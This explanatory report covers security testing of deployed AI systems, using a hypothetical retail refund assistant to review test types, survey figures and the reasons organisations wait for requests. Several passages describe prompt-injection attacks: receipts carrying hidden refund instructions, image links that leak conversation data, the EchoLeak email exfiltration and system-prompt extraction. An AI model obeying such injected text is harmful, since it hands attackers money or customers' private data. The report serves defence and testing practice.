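# Security testing of deployed AI systems: why it often waits for a request, and what a standing programme covers

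## The parts of a deployed AI system and the kinds of test

A deployed AI system is a model, together with the instructions, data, tools and software around it, that an organisation's staff or customers use. Examples include a chatbot on a shop's website and an assistant that summarises contracts for a law firm. Testing the security of such a system means trying to make it leak information, spend money or take actions its owner did not intend, before an attacker does. Many organisations test only when a customer, an auditor or a manager asks them to. The necessary scope of a test depends on what the system contains.

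### A refund assistant, part by part

A hypothetical retailer has an assistant on its website that answers customers' questions, reads order records and help pages, accepts uploaded receipts, and can issue refunds of up to £100 without staff approval. The assistant is built on a large language model, a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what should come next. The retailer pays a cloud company for access to the model and has built the rest of the system itself.

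Suppose a customer tells a shop's AI assistant that a kettle arrived broken. The surrounding web software, meaning the login, the chat window and the code behind them, receives the message and places it inside a longer text. That text opens with standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, which set the assistant's tone, permitted subjects and refund rules. Retrieval adds the customer's order record and the help page on returns, and memory adds notes from earlier conversations. The model processes all of this together and produces a reply, which may include a call to a tool, in this case the function that pays out a refund. Guardrails, which are filters or rules, check the text on its way in and out, and logs record what happened.

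The provider trains the model, sets its built-in safety behaviour and decides when to replace it with a newer version. The retailer, as the deployer, is responsible for nearly everything else. Microsoft's guidance on shared responsibility for AI assigns security duties mostly to whoever performs the task, so the customer's share grows as it moves from buying a finished product to building its own. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), goes further by naming an accountable party for each kind of text that reaches the model.

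| Text reaching the model | Deployer runs the model itself | Deployer builds on a managed platform | Deployer buys a finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Deployer | Deployer | Application developer |
| Retrieved documents | Deployer | Shared | Application developer |
| Text governing tool calls | Deployer | Agent platform's provider | Application developer |
| Built-in safety prompts | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

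The retailer builds on a managed platform. For that case, CoSAI's table marks retrieved documents as a shared responsibility, even though CoSAI's stated principle is that every component should have exactly one accountable party. These documents are also the most likely place for a stranger's text to get in, so the retailer would be wise to treat them as its own responsibility.

CoSAI works through a similar case, in which an attacker tricks a customer chatbot into exposing personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to the trick and for documenting it. The platform provider is responsible for keeping clients' systems separate. The application developer is responsible for the guardrails and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data, and the deploying organisation is responsible for deciding which data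 the chatbot could reach. The retailer is both developer and deployer, so it has the last two responsibilities, and the model provider's tests of the bare model will not have covered either.

### How these systems differ from ordinary software

An ordinary program that takes 10 per cent off £100 returns £90 every time, so a tester can write down the right answer in advance. But the assistant's explanation of the returns policy varies from run to run, because the software draws each token (a word or part of a word) from a set of probabilities produced by the model. The AI company Thinking Machines pointed out in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that commercial services still give varying answers at a temperature of zero, the setting at which the software should always choose the most probable token. One refusal therefore proves little to a security tester, since an attack that fails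 today may work later with the same words.

It is also impossible to list every wording an attacker might try. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, by the security firm NVISO, describes a team that shipped a chatbot with a single rule, never to reveal its internal instructions. The team had tested the rule against known tricks, but two days after launch a user extracted the instructions with a variation the automated tests had not included.

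Some parts of the system are still predictable. NVISO lists input validation, authentication and rate limiting among those that testers can check with traditional methods. If the retailer's refund function enforces the £100 ceiling in code, a request for £101 must fail every time, and an ordinary test can confirm that it does. No such test is possible if the ceiling is only written in the standing instructions.

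The deeper difference is that a model takes in data and instructions through one channel. This makes *prompt injection* possible, in which text causes a model to follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text, as when a customer claims to be a store manager and tells the refund assistant to ignore its rules. In indirect injection, the text is in material that the model reads. For example, a receipt might contain a faint instruction for any system that processes it to approve the largest refund available. The person who uploads the receipt may have written the instruction or may never have noticed it.

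Security staff often treat prompt injection as a form of SQL injection, which they already know. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the values so that the database never confuses them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in December 2025 that the comparison is dangerous because a model has no equivalent safeguard; it only predicts the next token and has no inherent distinction between data and instructions. Training a model to favour its owner's instructions, or marking untrusted passages, makes a successful attack less likely but does not create a boundary between data and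 instructions.

David C's remedy is to limit what a fooled model can do. One rule of thumb in the article is that a model reading text from some party should have only that party's privileges. Customers can't issue refunds, so under this rule the refund assistant shouldn't be able to issue them after reading a customer's receipt, even though its job is to issue refunds based on receipts. The retailer therefore has to put the safeguard outside the model, for instance in code that compares each refund with the order record before any money moves.

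A weakness therefore often has no patch that removes it. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) give the example of images altered to fool a classifier, which researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress on defences. They add that conventional security has such cases too. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, and neither does the Border Gateway Protocol, the insecure but entrenched system that routes traffic between networks. In both cases the industry blocks known attacks and adds layers of defence to make new ones harder. Sinha and colleagues recommend handling AI weaknesses the same way, treating prompt injection as a permanent class and each working attack as a separate finding within it.

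Security experts disagree about how far prompt injection can be mitigated. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) expect layered defences to largely contain it, as they have the buffer overflow, a memory flaw that was widespread in software in the early 2000s. David C thinks there is a good chance that it will never be properly mitigated, and advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. On either view, a repair makes an attack rarer or less damaging, so the retailer's test plan needs to include later checks that it still does.

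### Four kinds of test

A *vulnerability scan* is an automated search for known defects. Scanners probe a system to identify the software it runs, then compare the versions with a list of those known to have flaws. Scanners for web applications also send requests designed to expose common mistakes. NCSC's *Vulnerability scanning tools and services* recommends scanning infrastructure at least monthly and applications whenever they change, but warns that scanning cannot match the breadth or depth of manual testing. On the refund assistant, a scan might catch an outdated component that opens uploaded receipts. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a similar flaw in a generative AI service that used an old version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. A malicious video file could have let an attacker reach internal resources, and updating FFmpeg fixed the flaw. The same scan would miss a receipt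 with instructions printed on it, because nothing in the software is out of date or misconfigured.

A *penetration test* is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a system, ending in a report of its weaknesses. The NCSC's definition, reproduced in Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, describes gaining assurance in a system "by attempting to breach some or all of that system's security" with the tools and techniques of an adversary. Rey (2025), in *3 Vulnerabilities in Generative AI Systems and How Penetration Testing Can Help*, describes how this works when the target contains a language model. Testers try to extract the standing instructions, which show an attacker what else is worth trying. They also check whether the application displays the model's output safely. In one demonstration, a planted document made the model include an image link in its answer,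 with details of the conversation in the link's address. When the user's browser loaded the image, it sent those details to the attacker's server. Finally, testers look for permissions that the model has and the user lacks, which for the refund assistant means asking it for another customer's orders.

The gaps in a penetration test depend mostly on its dates and agreed scope. A two-week test in March covers the assistant only as it was then. Testers assigned to look for theft and leakage may never check whether the assistant gives dangerous advice about a faulty heater.

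*Red teaming* starts from an adversary's goal. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to the Prussian army's war games, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. A red team working on the retailer might try to collect £100 refunds for goods that nobody bought, using any combination of forged receipts, stolen logins and persuasive chat that works. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise choosing the harmful outcome first and working back to the routes that lead there. Red teams testing AI systems often try to provoke harmful output too, and the Microsoft team also plays ordinary users who run into failures by accident.

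The weak point of red teaming is that two professions use the term but test different things. Sinha and colleagues drew on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported scanning for or exploiting flaws in the ordinary software around the model. The review covered published papers, not commercial engagements, so practice may be better. Still, a retailer that hires a red team for its assistant should find out whether the team knows how to attack the model, the surrounding software, or both. Even a team that knows both will pursue the attacks that lead to its goal and may leave others untried.

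A *benchmark evaluation* runs a fixed set of prompts through a model and scores the answers. The retailer could use one to compare two candidate models and see which more often refuses to help with fraud. But a benchmark measures harms that somebody has already defined, and a public one contains nothing about this retailer's refund rules. A high score in a provider's brochure is therefore evidence about the model, but very little evidence about the refund assistant. Bodies that write evaluation standards treat benchmarking and red-team testing as separate activities. A best-practice document of July 2026 from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-team testing and evaluations of agents that use tools.

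People use the phrase "AI pentesting" for both testing AI systems and testing with AI tools. Pentest-Tools.com's *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026), a survey of 158 security practitioners, covers both. It found that 74.1% use AI tools for scanning and discovery, and a separate question covered whether they test AI systems at all. CREST, a membership body for security-testing firms, reports that 85% of its survey respondents expect clients to ask about AI use in testing, but that figure concerns the testers' own tools and isn't evidence of demand for tests of chatbots. The two senses can overlap, as when Microsoft's PyRIT software uses one model to attack another. Here, testing always means testing of AI systems, whatever tools the testers use.

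### On request, or by rule

On-request testing happens only when a person or organisation asks for it. The audit firm Schellman writes in *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024) that most people, when asked the goal of such a test, will first say they need to satisfy a request for a report.

In February, the retailer's payment company might send a questionnaire to get evidence that the assistant is secure. The retailer hires testers for two weeks in March, fixes the problems they find and files the report. In May the provider retires the model, and the retailer moves to its successor. In July the developers add receipt uploads. The retailer has broken no rule, because nobody has asked for new evidence, but by the Christmas returns season the report on file covers neither the new model nor receipt uploads.

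A standing programme tests systems according to a rule rather than waiting for a request. It has a list of systems, a schedule, a set of events that trigger a new test, and a named owner. In the same year, the programme's owner at the retailer schedules monthly scans. The attacks that worked in March are stored as regression tests and run again after each change, so the new model is tested against them in May before customers use it. Receipt uploads also trigger a new test, and testers spend several days on forged and doctored receipts before the July launch. A red team tries the refund fraud in October, while there is still time to fix any problems it finds.

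The NCSC compares a penetration test to a financial audit, in which outsiders check that the finance team's daily bookkeeping is sound. If the retailer tests only on request, it has the outside check but not the routine testing that the check is meant to confirm. Requests still come under a standing programme, and the owner answers the payment company's next questionnaire with the latest results.

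## How many organisations test their AI systems, and when

In *AI pentesting in 2026*, a Pentest-Tools.com survey of 158 security practitioners, 75.3% said they already test AI-powered systems, about two thirds of them on request. That total consists of 49.4% who test when a client or stakeholder requests it and 25.9% who test regularly. Another 17.1% expect to start within a year, and 7.6% neither test such systems nor expect to soon.

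### How far the 158 answers can be trusted

Pentest-Tools.com sells software for scanning and penetration testing, so it benefits if readers conclude that they test too little. It collected the answers online on 17 and 18 June 2026 and accepted only people who used AI-assisted tools in their security work. These people probably encounter AI systems more often than others in the profession, which would make 75.3% too high for the profession overall. A random sample of 158 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points on the 49.4%, and the real uncertainty is larger because this sample wasn't random.

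The survey also counts people rather than organisations, so one consultant may test for thirty clients, and two engineers may share an employer. Consultants work on request by trade, so they alone might explain the result. Consultants and staff of managed security providers made up 10% of respondents, or about 16 people. Roughly 78 respondents test on request and 41 regularly. If all 16 were among the 78, removing them would leave 62 out of 103, or 60%, testing on request. Penetration testers and red teamers, another 18%, may also work for outside clients. Removing them too, on the same assumption, lowers the share to about 45%. Consultants therefore can't account for the whole pattern, though they may account for a good part of its size.

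The answers give little information about how often anyone tests, because Pentest-Tools.com's summary does not define "regularly". Someone who tests each January because a policy requires it could reasonably answer "regularly", even though a tester in the on-request group whose clients ask every month tests more often.

### Checks before launch

Executives report more checking than practitioners do. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of organisations have a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. This includes 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that assess them once. Roughly a third have no process. The respondents include chief executives and chief information security officers. The Forum is a membership body for large companies and doesn't sell security tests, though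 some of its members do.

The rise from 37% to 64% is the best evidence that practice is changing, provided the two years' respondents were similar, but it covers only assessments made before deployment. The retailer would count towards the 64% if someone had reviewed the refund assistant before launch, even if nobody reviewed it again when the developers added receipt uploads. A periodic review before deployment could mean either several reviews of one tool during its purchase or one review of each new tool as it arrives. The World Economic Forum takes the 40% who reported periodic reviews as a sign of progress towards continuous assurance, but about 60% of organisations in the same data either assessed their tools once or had no process at all.

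### Large companies, and a misquoted 89%

HackerOne (2026) surveyed security leaders in six countries in January and February 2026, all at organisations with annual revenue of at least $250 million. Two thirds of them (66%) reported formally testing at least 61% of the systems they run that use AI or machine learning. HackerOne sells AI red teaming and runs bug bounties, in which organisations pay outside researchers for the flaws they report.

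IT Brief New Zealand's *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap* (2026) misreports one figure from this survey, stating that 89% of organisations lack comprehensive testing for AI systems. In HackerOne's press release, 89% is the share of leaders in the low-coverage group who reported an AI-related attack or vulnerability in the past year. The article gives this correct meaning further down. The confusion may have started with the release's headline, which describes the low-coverage group as organisations that "lack testing". The misreported figure would mean that only one organisation in nine tests its AI systems comprehensively, but two in three put themselves above the 61% line.

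The 28-point "AI Security Gap" in the same release is also flawed. HackerOne subtracts the 66% from 94%, the share of leaders whose organisations run more AI systems than a year ago. But an organisation can add systems and test every one of them, so the difference has no clear meaning. *The Expanding AI Attack Surface*, HackerOne's page presenting the full study, uses a better definition, which places an organisation in the gap if it tests 60% or less of its AI systems. More than a third of the 303 leaders surveyed work at such organisations.

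Even so, the published figures are consistent with average coverage anywhere from about 40% to about 86%. The average is about 40% if every organisation above the line tests exactly 61% of its systems and the others test none. It is about 86% if those above the line test all their systems and the others test 60%.

The word "formally" is also loose. *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don't*, an article for HackerOne by Stephens, the founder of a security consultancy, lists the seven testing methods that the leaders reported using. They include guardrail tools and monitoring, which restrict or watch a system in use without anyone attacking it. The article also reports that 54% of the leaders plan to begin using outside testers for AI within a year. Those leaders presumably weren't using them yet, so at the start of 2026 more than half of these large organisations had probably never had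 an outside specialist test their AI.

HackerOne limited its survey to people who help to track, manage or test their organisation's AI, so many respondents were assessing their own work. The company reports that organisations testing 91% or more of their systems are 16% less likely to report an incident. It concludes that testing coverage reduces the likelihood of an incident, but a single survey can't establish that. Better-funded security teams may test more and also suffer fewer attacks for other reasons. The figure also counts vulnerabilities as well as attacks, so a flaw that a team finds through thorough testing is reported as an incident.

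### Businesses of every size

Most businesses are far smaller than HackerOne's respondents. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), official statistics from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), provides the only figures here from a random sample. The research company Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone, and weighted the answers to match UK businesses by size, sector and region.

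Among businesses that used AI, were adopting it or were considering it, 24% had cyber security practices or processes to manage its risks. A further 38% planned to introduce them within twelve months, and 31% had no plans to.

The 24% is a share of a group of businesses, about a third of which had not yet adopted any AI tool and so had nothing to test. Across all businesses, 21% had adopted AI and about 7% had practices for its risks. If all of that 7% had already adopted AI, the share of adopters with such practices would be about 35%, still a minority.

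An organisation can also have a security practice for AI without testing its AI systems. DSIT's *AI cyber security survey* (2024), a telephone survey of 350 UK businesses, used very similar wording and then asked what the practices were. Interviewers had a short list of expected answers, drawn from the most common replies in a pilot: making sure nobody shares personal data with third parties, firewalls for AI, and AI-driven tools for detecting attacks. None of these is a test of an AI system. The sample over-represented medium and large firms, and DSIT warns against treating it as typical of UK businesses, but the list shows what people in charge of security had in mind when they said they had practices in place.

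In the newer survey, DSIT found that only 13% of UK businesses had carried out a penetration test on any system in the preceding year, so the share that had tested an AI system this way must be smaller.

Small firms dominate these averages. Excluding sole traders, 81% of businesses have fewer than ten staff, and DSIT's technical report says such firms typically have less mature security. Large businesses were more likely to have adopted AI, at 45% against 21% overall. The report also cautions that organisations may give answers that flatter them. The results are therefore a poor guide to a national retailer or a bank, though they are more useful than any vendor's survey for understanding an ordinary firm that has just added a chatbot to its website.

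### Whether the testing was designed for AI

HFS Research's *Reliable AI at scale requires trust engineering, not legacy QE* is about the kind of testing companies do. (QE is quality engineering, the work of checking that software does what it should.) HFS surveyed 101 quality and technology leaders at US companies, with data from June 2026. Its partner in the research was QualiZeal, which sells quality engineering services and stands to gain if companies decide their present methods are out of date. Deccan Chronicle reported the results on 11 November in *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (2026).

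Among the leaders, 15% said they had an approach built specifically for testing AI systems. Another 36% had made minor adaptations to existing methods, and 16% used those methods unchanged. The remaining 34% recognised that AI needs a different approach but hadn't put one into operation.

Only 3% of companies told HFS Research that they don't validate how their AI behaves in production, so the 85% figure doesn't mean that 85% of companies don't test. The most common method, used by 73%, is to have developers or quality engineers review a sample of the system's output by hand. This could catch an assistant that misstates the returns policy, but it probably wouldn't show how the assistant responds to a forged receipt, because the sample may not include anyone who tried one.

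Methods closer to a security test are rarer. Some 26% use red teaming or other adversarial testing, and 14% use an external audit or assessment. The 26% is hard to interpret because the survey answer described the red teaming as ad hoc and not systematic, and there was no separate answer for scheduled red teaming. Quality leaders may also be unaware of what their security colleagues do, since only 5% of respondents said that the security department owns AI quality. And 43% of the companies didn't yet have generative AI in production, so some of the leaders were describing methods they'd had little chance to use.

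### Why the figures disagree

Much of the disagreement between the five surveys disappears if the same organisation answers all of them. Suppose the retailer that tests only on request is large enough to qualify for each survey, and that it looked over the refund assistant once before launch. Its only test since then was in March, before it introduced the current model and receipt uploads.

| Survey | What respondents described | How the retailer would count |
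|---|---|---|
| *AI pentesting in 2026* | When they test AI systems | Its testers work on request |
| World Economic Forum | Whether they assess AI tools before deployment | Has a process, used once |
| HackerOne | What share of AI systems they formally test | All of them, since it has one and tested it |
| DSIT | Whether they have practices for AI risks | Has practices |
| HFS Research | How far they have changed their testing for AI | Minor adaptations |

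Although its evidence is out of date, the retailer looks respectable in nearly every survey and comes out at the very top in HackerOne's. Only the Pentest-Tools.com question shows that nobody would have tested the assistant without an outside request.

Survey figures differ partly because of the verbs used in the questions. An organisation can assess a product by reading the supplier's security documents, or review it in a meeting, but testing it requires somebody to attack the system and record what happens. A survey that counts any of these activities will produce a higher figure than one that counts only attacks.

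Respondents also see different parts of the work. A chief information security officer knows that the company has a policy of checking AI tools before launch, but may not know how often project teams skip the check. A penetration tester sees only the systems sent for testing. Both can answer honestly and still give very different figures.

An organisation that reports testing 91% of its AI systems is counting only the systems it knows about. In HackerOne's survey, only 55% of leaders said they fully track unsanctioned AI use, meaning tools that staff adopt without approval. *AI pentesting in 2026* reports that 33.5% of practitioners include the risks of unsanctioned use in their assessments, while 53.2% have discussed doing so without making it formal.

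### What can be said with confidence

Most large organisations now check the security of AI tools in some way before using them, and more do so than in 2025. Repeated checking is less common. In the two surveys that cover it, 26% of practitioners and 40% of organisations reported it. Both figures are more likely to be too high than too low, because the practitioners already worked with AI and executives tend to report policy as if it were practice. At the end of 2025, most UK businesses of all sizes that used AI or were considering it had no security practices for it.

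Among practitioners who test AI systems, working on request is probably more common than working to a schedule. The 49.4% figure describes 158 individuals whom a vendor recruited, so it doesn't show that half of all organisations test only when asked. None of the five surveys measured how many AI systems now in use have been tested since they last changed, which is what a customer of the retailer would most want to know.

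## Why testing waits until someone asks

The evidence on why organisations wait is mostly indirect. It comes from firms that sell security services, surveys about who is in charge of AI, interviews with testers, and an economic argument that predates chatbots. Some of the causes are common to all computer security, since most UK businesses go a year without any penetration test. Others come from how companies buy and build AI.

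### Weak demand from clients

Sellers of AI security services say they would offer more if clients asked for more. In the winter of 2025 to 2026, the research company Pye Tait Consulting questioned 50 of these sellers for DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), equivalent to about 45% of the UK providers known at the time.

Pye Tait asked providers to rate, from 1 to 10, how much interest clients had shown over the previous six to twelve months. The average was 6.9 for the secure design of AI systems, 7.2 for secure development, and 6.2 for the stages from deployment to retirement. Sellers of ordinary software security gave averages between 5.8 and 6.2, so clients seem to care at least as much about securing AI as about securing other software. Clients showed the least interest in securing AI systems already in use, which need repeated testing. The gap is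 weak evidence, because it is only about one point and just 37 providers rated the later stages.

Providers who reported high interest mostly put it down to clients wanting to prevent data breaches. They also mentioned disruption to services, attacks through suppliers, and regulation. Those who reported low interest said clients didn't prioritise security, underestimated the chance or harm of a breach, or thought their existing measures were enough. Some providers added that interest can be limited when it follows a client's contract cycle, which is how on-request testing looks to the seller.

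Pye Tait also asked what, apart from money, would encourage providers to offer more AI security services. Of the 47 who answered, 71% chose a substantial increase in client demand and 51% chose legislation. Only 33% of the software security firms chose client demand, which suggests that a shortage of clients is a particular problem in AI and that the 71% doesn't just reflect sellers' usual wish for more customers.

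The market is still growing. DSIT counted 66 AI security providers in its 2025 analysis and 111 a year later, although the first count may have missed some. Providers mentioned penetration testing more often than any other service, so a client who wants a test can find a provider.

DSIT's market study recommends raising awareness among technology producers and their customers, along with incentives and enforcement. Awareness alone would probably have a modest effect. In DSIT's breaches survey, 38% of businesses that recalled government guidance on cyber security had made changes as a result, while 46% had done nothing.

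### Shared or missing ownership

If no outsider has asked for a test, somebody inside the organisation has to order it. HFS Research also asked the quality and technology leaders in its survey who owned AI quality at their companies. Of those leaders, 29% said that several teams shared the job with no single owner, and another 8% said that nobody was clearly accountable. The combined 37% is a share of all the leaders surveyed, including the 43% whose companies had no generative AI in production, although Deccan Chronicle reported it as a share of enterprises running AI in production.

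In a further 32% of companies, the owner was either the data science team or the developers who had deployed the system, so these teams would have to commission an attack on their own work.

At the retailer, the web team might run the chat window while the finance team sets the refund rules and the data team chooses the model. When the provider retires the model in May, each team could reasonably assume that another is checking the replacement. A questionnaire from the payment company avoids this problem because it has a deadline and somebody has to answer it.

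Security chiefs give a more reassuring picture. In *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (2026), Hinton reported on a survey of 514 chief information security officers by IANS, a security research firm, and Artico Search, a recruiter. Only 15% to 19%, depending on company size, said no single executive was accountable for AI governance. Among companies with revenue of $10 billion or more, 65% had a head of AI security, though only 18% had made it a dedicated role.

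The two surveys asked about different things. An executive who is accountable for AI governance may write the acceptable-use policy but have no testers or testing budget. Hinton reported that the security chief was primarily accountable for AI governance at only 7% of the largest companies. Artico, which recruits executives, has a commercial interest, as does the sponsor of the HFS research.

Neither survey compared how often companies with and without an owner test their systems. Having no owner plausibly leads companies to test only on request, but an owner with no schedule can wait for a request too.

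### The belief that someone else has tested it

Clients almost never list their AI systems when asked what to include in a yearly penetration test, according to Clone Systems' *Why Your Annual Penetration Test Isn’t Covering Your AI Systems*. Clone Systems sells such tests, so it has an interest in finding gaps in them, but its explanations are specific enough to check. Sometimes the security team doesn't know that another department has adopted an AI tool. Sometimes the client assumes that its website test covers its AI assistant, or that the supplier is responsible for security.

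The retailer's yearly web test would include the page with the chat window. A tester might check the login and type fragments of code into the chat box to see whether a browser runs them. If both checks pass, the report lists the page as tested. A manager could easily assume the assistant had passed too, although nobody has tried to persuade it to give a refund or uploaded a receipt containing instructions for it.

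In DSIT's breaches survey, 38% of businesses said security wasn't a major concern when they bought software because they bought from established companies, and another 12% didn't consider it at all. The question covered all software, not just AI systems. Answers also varied greatly with business size, and 69% of large businesses said they considered security to a large extent. Trust in suppliers therefore explains why testing waits at small firms better than it does at national retailers.

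Relying on the supplier's testing is partly justified, because large providers do test their products and a small business has neither the access nor the skill to examine the inside of a commercial model. But the supplier's tests don't cover what the customer adds, such as a retailer's refund tool or, as Clone Systems points out, the login credentials the system carries.

Even a finished product from an established company can contain a serious weakness. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that works across a company's emails and documents. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed a flaw in it called EchoLeak. A single crafted email could make Copilot read internal files and send their contents to an attacker, without the user clicking anything.

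### Testing at the end of a project

Suppose testers discover that an AI refund assistant obeys instructions printed on the receipts that customers upload. The developers can add a separate check before any money moves if they are still designing the upload feature. But if the launch is on Monday, fixing the problem will delay it, and somebody will have to explain the delay to the directors. A manager with a launch date therefore has a reason not to look for problems.

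Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, found this kind of resistance in interviews with 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. Interviewees typically described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and in four cases just before release. One tester at an outsourcing firm recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

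Another outsourced tester had worked on weather-forecasting software. The team got into its underlying system and paused the sensors that supplied the AI. The team also generated false reports of weather disasters, which the leaders at first thought might be useful for social media promotion. Later the leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defenders could not fix it.

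The testers often had little standing to resist. Ren and colleagues describe a government project in which six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team made up entirely of part-time interns. Some companies also aimed to do only as much as outsiders would notice. An engineer at an e-commerce platform said the company would aim to be "the second least" compliant on AI safety, because that was enough to avoid regulators' attention.

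These accounts show how pressure can work, but not how common it is. Ren and colleagues recruited through social networks and personal referrals, and more than half of the participants had under a year's experience of red teaming. Much of their work concerned harmful content, such as biased or banned text, rather than theft or leakage. Both accounts of pressure to let the defenders win came from outsourced testers. Everyone interviewed worked on testing or close to it, so the study can't show how often managers avoid ordering a test.

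Some companies responded well. The team behind a psychological therapy assistant arranged for a counsellor to support test users who showed signs of distress. Some late testing is unavoidable, because testers can't attack a refund tool until it has been built. Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development, so that developers find the first problems while the design is still easy to change.

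### Price and budgets

In the UK market study, Pye Tait asked providers to estimate what one customer pays in a year for each of their most popular services. The answers covered 236 AI security services from 48 providers.

| Estimated yearly cost to one customer | Share of AI security services |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% |
| Between these extremes, or no estimate | 28% |
| £50,000 or more | 37% |

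Expensive services were much less common in ordinary software security, where only 7% cost £50,000 or more. DSIT's report concludes from the wide range of prices and flexible payment options that cost is less likely to be a significant barrier for smaller organisations developing AI or software.

The figures don't support a conclusion that strong. The services include training and governance advice as well as tests, and a firm that needs someone to attack its refund tool can't use a free training course instead. Some providers were still at the proof-of-concept stage, which may explain some of the free services. The £50,000 services may mostly serve large clients, since many providers said they charge larger customers more. Providers also reported their own prices, in broad bands, and often said they had no average customer.

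Spending £50,000 costs the retailer as much as 500 fraudulent refunds at the £100 limit. If the assistant pays out only a few thousand pounds a month and fraud is the only worry, a manager could reasonably refuse.

A company that can afford a test may still have no budget for it. In the HFS Research survey, 57% of leaders said their quality teams had taken on security and vulnerability testing in the previous 18 to 24 months. Only 24% said that budget and staff had fully kept pace with all the new work, and 6% said that budget and staff had shrunk. A customer's request makes the money easier to find because the manager can weigh the cost of the test against the value of the contract. Tests also take developers' time, and companies that haven't fixed the problems found in earlier tests have little interest in paying to find more.

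### Who bears the loss

A more general explanation comes from economics. Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that problems are likely when the party who could protect a system isn't the one who would suffer if it failed.

Anderson's main evidence came from cash machines. If a customer in the United States disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in these countries grew careless, until widespread fraud forced them to take notice. American banks suffered much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

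The refund assistant can fail in ways that hurt different people. If it pays refunds for goods that nobody bought, the retailer loses money and has a good reason to test for that failure. If it shows one customer's orders and address to a stranger, most of the harm falls on the customer, who can't test the assistant. The retailer can, but it has less reason to test for this failure.

This can stop a worthwhile test. Suppose, using invented figures, that a £10,000 test would remove a one-in-ten chance of a leak this year. The leak would cost customers £150,000 in fraud and wasted time, and the retailer £30,000 in staff time and lost sales. The test would prevent an expected loss of £18,000 (a tenth of £180,000), so it is worth its price to the customers and the retailer combined. But the retailer's expected saving is only £3,000, so a manager who counts only the retailer's money will turn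 the test down. If a law or contract moved another £80,000 of the loss onto the retailer, its expected saving would rise to £11,000, more than the price of the test.

Fear of a damaged reputation could have the same effect, and some providers in the UK market study said it does drive clients' interest. But such damage seems uncommon. In DSIT's breaches survey, only 3% of businesses that had identified a breach or attack reported harm to their reputation. Most of the breaches and attacks were phishing (fraudulent messages), though, and a leak of customers' orders might be more embarrassing. The comparison of banks is also limited, since it covers one industry in countries that may have differed in other ways.

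Buyers also can't see how secure a product is. Anderson explained the consequences with an example from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers who think the odds are even will offer $2,000. At that price the owners of good cars won't sell, so buyers learn to expect a bad car and the price falls to $1,000.

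Suppose two suppliers offer the retailer a chatbot, and one charges more because it pays for thorough testing. If the retailer can't see the difference, it will probably buy the cheaper product, and the careful supplier will learn that testing loses sales. Shoppers have the same difficulty choosing between retailers. Anderson added that managers often buy from big-name suppliers, even when they know the product is worse, because they are less likely to be fired if something fails. Some of the businesses that told DSIT they rely on established companies may have been doing the same.

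Requesting a test report helps the buyer see part of what was hidden, but a seller who pays for the report can look for a lenient tester. Anderson saw this in government schemes for evaluating the security of products. In an early American scheme, the government carried out the evaluations it relied on. Later schemes let vendors choose and pay the evaluator, which gave them a reason to seek whoever asked the fewest questions or finished soonest. Licensing the evaluators was supposed to prevent this, but Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and found the approach satisfactory in none of them.

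When the retailer answers the payment company, it is in the same position as the vendor. It chooses the testers and agrees the scope with them, so it could leave out the refund tool and still send a clean report.

### When it makes sense to wait for a request

Despite these weaknesses, a request can make a test more useful. If the payment company wants to know whether the assistant can expose card details, the testers know what would count as a failure. The contract justifies the expense, and the payment company can reject the report. Ren and colleagues interviewed an engineer whose virtual try-on app at first didn't meet Apple's standards for release on the App Store. This put the team under great pressure, but the standards applied whatever the company's managers thought of the results.

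Routine testing can become an empty exercise if nobody reads the results. A tester at a social media company told Ren and colleagues that each member of a four-person team watched for a different set of banned keywords. The team discussed only these lists, not any broader goal. A standing programme could become equally empty if its owner counts completed tests but never asks what they found.

Many AI systems also carry little risk. The retailer might have a tool that drafts job adverts from public text, can't access any records, and sends every draft to a person for approval. An expensive test of that tool would be a waste. DSIT doesn't expect every organisation to run every kind of security check, because the right amount depends on each organisation's risks. Among businesses that had suffered a breach or attack, the median perceived cost of the most disruptive one was £0. The 95th percentile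 was only £4,000, or £10,000 for medium and large businesses.

These costs make a five-figure test look like poor value, but they are an uncertain guide to the cost of AI incidents. Businesses can only report the breaches they notice, and most of those in the survey were phishing. The incidents that would best justify a test are the very expensive ones, which DSIT warns are rare and hard for a survey of this size to measure.

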